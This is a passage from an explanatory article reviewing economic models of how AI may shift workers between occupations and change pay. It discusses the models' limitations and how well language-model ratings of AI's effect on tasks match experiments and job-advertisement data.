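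That 9 percent comes from lower barriers, without the productivity gains that widen pay gaps in the main model. It also depends on AI shortening retraining. Retraining could take longer if employers stop offering beginners the work people used to learn from, even if AI is a good tutor.

Althoff and Reichardt predict that many workers will change occupations. Some occupations lose more than half their workers, and many people move into science and engineering because AI has lowered the skill these fields require. This is hard to reconcile with the trial at IG Group, where developers and data scientists with AI still could not write articles as well as marketing specialists. The model also leaves out licensing requirements, so a clerk who could do an engineer's work with AI's help might still have no legal right to sign off a bridge.

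Older workers face the widest range of outcomes in this projection. They have had decades to build skills for one kind of work and have less time to profit from learning another, so their outcomes depend heavily on whether they happened to choose the right kind of work. Everyone still gains in the moderate scenario, and for people already working when AI arrives, the gain is worth a permanent pay rise of 15 to 45 percent. In a variant where AI doesn't augment anybody's work, some people lose, but the average gain is still 11 percent.

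These gains don't account for the risk of unemployment, because in the model everyone who leaves an occupation starts in another at once. Althoff and Reichardt also kept only people who never went more than 18 months between jobs. That makes it easier to trace how skills develop, but it removes the people who had the most trouble finding another job, whose experience matters most for forecasting displacement.

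The model is also better at predicting broad moves than exact ones. The simulated rates of movement between 22 broad groups of occupations have a correlation of 0.56 with the real rates, but for more detailed occupations the correlation is only 0.20. For example, the projection might be right that clerks will move into technical work but be unable to help a clerk choose between two courses.

### How good the ratings are

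All three projections rely on language models' estimates of what AI can do. Althoff and Reichardt used GPT-4o, gpt-oss and Qwen 2.5, which came out in 2024 and 2025, and compared the estimated time savings with the results of 20 experiments. The averages are close, at 29 percent for the estimates and about 24 percent for the experiments. But the estimate is exactly 30 percent for 17 of the 20, while the experimental results range from people working 19 percent slower to people getting 65 percent more done. The estimates seem adequate for predicting average pay, but much less so for predicting which kinds of work AI will speed up most.

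Simplification matters most for inequality, and it is harder to check. Two economists rated how much skill various tasks in their own profession would require with AI, and the average of their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the average of the language models' ratings. But the projection depends on how much AI has lowered the skill required. Raters can disagree about that and still agree about the level, because tasks that are hard without AI are mostly still hard with it.

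Job advertisements provide an independent test. Althoff and Reichardt measured the expertise in American advertisements with Autor and Thompson's vocabulary method. Before 2022, expertise followed the same trend in occupations with high and low predicted simplification. Since then, it has fallen in occupations with higher predicted simplification. By early 2026, expertise in an occupation one standard deviation higher in predicted simplification had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations relative to others. Mentions of skills and of technical tools such as Python also fell.

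This is the best evidence so far that the simplification ratings correspond to real changes in jobs. However, the method relies on the wording of job advertisements, and since 2022 employers have begun using AI to write them, probably first in office occupations, where predicted simplification is high. The resulting change in wording could look like a change in what the jobs require.

In an earlier test based on pay, Althoff and Reichardt reported in November 2025 that occupations their model predicted would benefit from AI had begun to receive a larger share of total pay after ChatGPT's release. By mid-2025, about 8 percent of the predicted long-run effect had appeared. The November 2025 version predicted that average pay would rise by 24 percent and that mathematical skill would become more valuable, whereas the June 2026 version predicts a 28 percent rise in average pay and a slight fall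 in the value of mathematical skill.

Another limitation is that both many-skill models use career records from the NLSY79, whose participants were born between 1957 and 1964 and took their skill tests around 1980. The same skills may have a different value for people starting work now. Freund and Mann partly address this by giving occupations a different mix of tasks before and after 2000. Their model then reproduces the rise in the return to social skill that other researchers have measured, and the polarization of employment. This is a fair test of whether the model can handle changing jobs, but it does not test the model on new people, because the model was estimated on the same careers.

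Neither Althoff and Reichardt nor Hosseini and Lichtinger let AI create new tasks or change how employers bundle tasks into jobs. Althoff and Reichardt's method could include new tasks, but someone would first have to guess those tasks and the skills they will require.
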